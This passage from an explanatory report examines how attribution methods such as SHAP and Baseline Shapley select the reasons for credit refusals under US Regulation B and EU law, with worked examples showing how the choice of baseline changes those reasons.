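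The text for the whole data set says that high AST and ALT levels suggest liver damage, but the chart it accompanies shows average score sizes, which have no direction. The direction seems to come from general medical knowledge. If the liver model had learned the opposite pattern for ALT, the text could have been the same, and a doctor checking the model would have missed the error.

Dwiyanti and colleagues found during development that ChatGPT sometimes confused the symbols for the average prediction and the patient's own prediction. Swapping them would make an above-average risk look below average. They added instructions for the model that define the symbols and state that a prediction is not a diagnosis.

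They then asked five lay people and two doctors to rate how clear, relevant and helpful three displays felt, on a scale from 1 to 5. The lay people's average rose from 1.55 for SHAP charts alone to 2.64 with a generic text and 3.28 with the package's text. The doctors' ratings were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2. They did not check the sentences against the scores or test what the readers had concluded, so a fluent text with a wrong sign could have received the same ratings.

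## Giving reasons for a refused loan

A lender in the United States that refuses someone credit must tell them why, or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. For each refusal, the lender must therefore decide which facts about the applicant counted against them. This makes credit refusals a good practical test of whether attribution scores can identify harmful features.

The duty to give reasons dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a law against discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, issues Regulation B, which puts the Act into practice. Under the regulation (CFPB, *§ 1002.9 Notifications*), a lender normally has 30 days to respond to a complete application. The reasons it gives for a refusal must be specific and include the principal ones. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying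 score is not enough.

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) describes two purposes of the notice, citing court rulings and a Senate report. One is to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. The other is to tell applicants the reasons, so that they can try to improve their credit or correct a mistake in their records.

### What counts as a reason

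The CFPB's official interpretation of the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons to describe accurately the factors the lender actually scored and forbids leaving out a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that giving more than four is unlikely to help.

Every factor on a refusal notice counted against the applicant, so the notice doesn't need to give each one a plus or minus sign. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. It can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", and an applicant who reads "number of credit accounts" can't tell whether they had too many or too few. The CFPB's sample form is more helpful, with entries such as "insufficient number of credit references provided".

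For lenders that use a scoring system, the interpretation describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average and select the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The average can cover all applicants or only those whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. Any other method with substantially similar results is also acceptable.

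When the score is a weighted sum, both methods give Shapley values. An applicant earns wᵢxᵢ points on factor i, and the comparison group earns wᵢE[Xᵢ] on average. The difference is wᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), which is the SHAP formula for a linear model. Under the interpretation, a lender may therefore use signed scores to find reasons, and may choose between two baselines.

### The rules as they stand in 2026

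The CFPB issued two circulars on how the duty applies to algorithms. According to the 2022 circular, a lender can't excuse a missing or inaccurate reason by saying that its model is too complicated to understand. A footnote adds that methods for explaining a model after the fact only approximate it, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) warns lenders against ticking the nearest reason on the sample form. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, for example, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough.

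The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. The duty to give reasons for a refusal remains. The 2023 circular describes such documents as general statements of policy that impose no legal requirements on outside parties.

The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026 but left the notice requirements and their official interpretation unchanged, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) confirm in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* lists three changes: the rule no longer recognises liability for policies with discriminatory effects but no discriminatory intent, it narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, and it restricts lending programmes for disadvantaged groups. The GAO, the audit agency of Congress, gives the effective date as 21 July 2026. Two organisations sued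 over these three changes on 29 October, but did not challenge the notices (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

### Three answers for the same applicant

The applicant whom the small lender refused scored 0.49 against a pass mark of 0.6. The two official comparisons, and the distance from each feature's best possible value, give the following results:

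| Feature | Against all applicants | Against those who barely passed | Distance from the best value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | +0.05 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| Income | 0 | −0.03 | 0.15 |
| Length of credit history | −0.06 | −0.04 | 0.16 |
| **First reason** | Length of history | Repayment record | Repayment record |

A lender that compared the refused applicant with the average of all applicants would give length of credit history as its only reason. If it instead used applicants who barely passed, it would list repayment record first, then length of credit history and income. The interpretation allows either comparison.

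The letter that gives only length of history explains the refusal poorly, because an applicant with a history of average length would have scored 0.55 and the lender would still have refused.

The comparison with all applicants can also leave a lender with no reason at all. Someone with 0.55 on every feature scores 0.55, which is too low for a loan but above average on everything. No factor falls below the average, yet the regulation requires a specific reason. Against those who barely passed, the same person scores −0.075 for repayment record, −0.015 for income and +0.03 for length of history. A comparison with people who passed always finds at least one shortfall, because the scores must have a negative total. (The problem is less serious for a lender that approves most of its applicants, since its average applicant would pass.)

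Shanklin and colleagues also favour comparing a refused applicant with one close to the pass mark. They argue that the lender has to explain in the notice why it refused the application instead of approving it, and that applicants need to learn where they fell short of the standard. An applicant far above the pass mark is a less useful comparison, because the lender doesn't require anyone to score that high.

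Distance from the best value is more useful to someone who wants to improve, since it shows how much each feature could still add. But it is unreliable for choosing the reasons for a refusal. Another applicant has a repayment record of 0.7, an income of 0.55 and a history of 0.3, and fails with a score of 0.575. The distances are 0.15, 0.135 and 0.14, so the repayment record ranks first. But that record equals the average among applicants who barely passed, so giving it as the reason for the refusal would be misleading.

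The distance also doesn't show what the applicant should do. The original applicant could pass by raising any one of the three features far enough, and knowing how far would be more useful than any of the columns. But the applicant might raise their income with one new job, whereas building a longer history would take years. *ReasonX* (2026), which describes a tool for querying explanations, treats the applicant's options for changing the outcome as a separate question from the reasons for the decision. In its credit example, only one of the suggested routes to approval remains after a user specifies that age can't change.

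An applicant who suspects a mistake has a different need. Suppose the length of history should have been recorded as 0.8, so that the correct score would be 0.61, enough for a loan. This applicant needs to see length of history somewhere on the list, and its rank hardly matters. With three features a lender can list every shortfall, but a model with dozens of features may produce far more than four shortfalls, and the ranking then determines which ones the applicant never gets to check.

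The order of reasons can also matter legally. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a company that uses a credit score to refuse someone must disclose the key factors that lowered the score. The Act defines these factors, usually at most four, as listed in order of their effect.

### Using Shapley values to write the notice

In a model with interactions, a factor has no fixed number of points to compare with an average. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair et al., 2022) proposes solving this with Baseline Shapley, which compares the applicant with one reference profile. The researchers worked at Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure.

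The method first groups related features into factors that an applicant would recognise, such as credit history. It then calculates each factor's Shapley value for predicted risk and gives the factors that add the most risk as the reasons for refusal. The calculation requires only repeated runs of the model, with no averaging over a population.

The procedure allows several reference profiles, including the point on the approval boundary nearest to the applicant. The paper's own illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of every predictor, which Shanklin and colleagues note is not tied to the standard for approval. In the loan example, if the small lender's applicants are spread evenly from 0 to 1 on every feature, this profile has 0.75 on each and would easily get a loan. Compared with this profile, the refused applicant scores −0.075 for repayment record, −0.075 for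 income and −0.11 for length of history, so length of history is again the first reason.

Even among references close to the cut-off for approval, the choice of reference can change the main reason given for a refusal. Sudjianto and Burakov used simulated credit-bureau data to compare refused applicants with passing ones whose estimated risk was at or just below the cut-off. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a long-overdue payment) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Delinquency was the first reason when this applicant was compared with a broad sample of those who had narrowly passed. When the comparison was with passing applicants who had more similar delinquency histories, and who used 27% of their credit on average, revolving credit use became the first reason.

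Both comparisons seem to fit the official wording. Comparison with the broad sample better explains a refusal, because comparing an applicant with other people who had missed payments partly cancels out the effect of the missed payments. Comparison with similar applicants is more useful to someone who can't undo a delinquency and wants to know how people with that kind of record still get credit. A lender that compared applicants with similar ones by default could lead them to think missed payments mattered less than they did.

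Grouping features also makes it harder to give the specific reasons that the notice requires. Sudjianto and Burakov treat credit limit, balance and the share of credit used as one factor, because any two of them determine the third. This prevents the method from testing impossible combinations. But a lender can't tell from a bad group score whether the balance was too high or the limit too low. The group's score also doesn't generally equal the sum of the separate features' ordinary SHAP scores.

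They also warn against using conditional weight of evidence, their measure of how much new information a characteristic adds, to give reasons for a refusal. A model can rely heavily on a characteristic that adds little new information, and the applicant is entitled to know what the lender scored.

Interactions between factors can keep the most useful reason out of the notice. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Baseline Shapley splits the 4 equally between the two interacting factors, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. If the applicant is 3.5 above the cut-off, correcting either omitted factor would be enough to get the loan, but correcting only one of the listed factors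 would not. If the figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

Ranking factors by what each could change on its own would fix this case, but it would fail when either of two bad factors is enough for a penalty, because changing only one would make no difference. CIU failed in the same way for the applicant with both a guarantor and a home. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the purposes of the notice count against splitting joint effects without further justification, but they don't propose a replacement rule. A practical answer would be to list both members of an interacting pair as one reason, although this becomes harder when many features interact.

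These studies test how the choice of method changes the reasons, but not whether applicants understand or benefit from them. The scores must also be stable before a lender can rely on them. In the repeated SHAP runs described earlier, the top three features for a loan applicant changed completely from one run to the next, so two letters about the same refusal could have had no reason in common. Baseline Shapley avoids this problem when it uses one fixed reference and few enough factors for an exact calculation, because it then involves no random sampling.

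A language model that turns the scores into a letter can't make an unstated baseline clear. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) includes a refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote for an applicant in a German credit data set. The applicant's predicted risk was 70%, above the limit of 25%. The letter gives the main reason as the loan's length of 48 months, compared with an average of around 18 months for approved applicants, and adds that the applicant's credit history "actually worked in your favor". The paper rates the letter as fully faithful, with every value, sign and rank correct, but this doesn't show whether the credit history was good enough for a loan. A letter to the small lender's applicant could likewise describe their repayment record as working in their favour, because it scored +0.05 against all applicants, even though it was the largest shortfall against those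 who barely passed.

### What European law asks for

European law is less specific about how to select reasons. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile-phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found that she was not creditworthy.

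The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex mathematical formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed description of every step. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must submit that information to the authority or court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's.

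The Court also suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. The small lender might tell the applicant that a repayment record of 0.82 instead of 0.6 would have led to approval. The Court did not make such a statement compulsory or approve it for every case. It suits an applicant who wants to improve better than a list of negative scores does. A European company might meet its duty largely by saying what would have changed the decision, which an American lender does not have to do.

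Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies if the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, and only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It can apply even when an employee makes the final choice. The organisation must explain the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself. Article 86 does not prescribe a baseline, a signed score or a statement of what would have changed the result.

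Under the Act's general timetable, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the requirements for high-risk systems of this kind until 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it is debatable whether a refused applicant can already rely on it.
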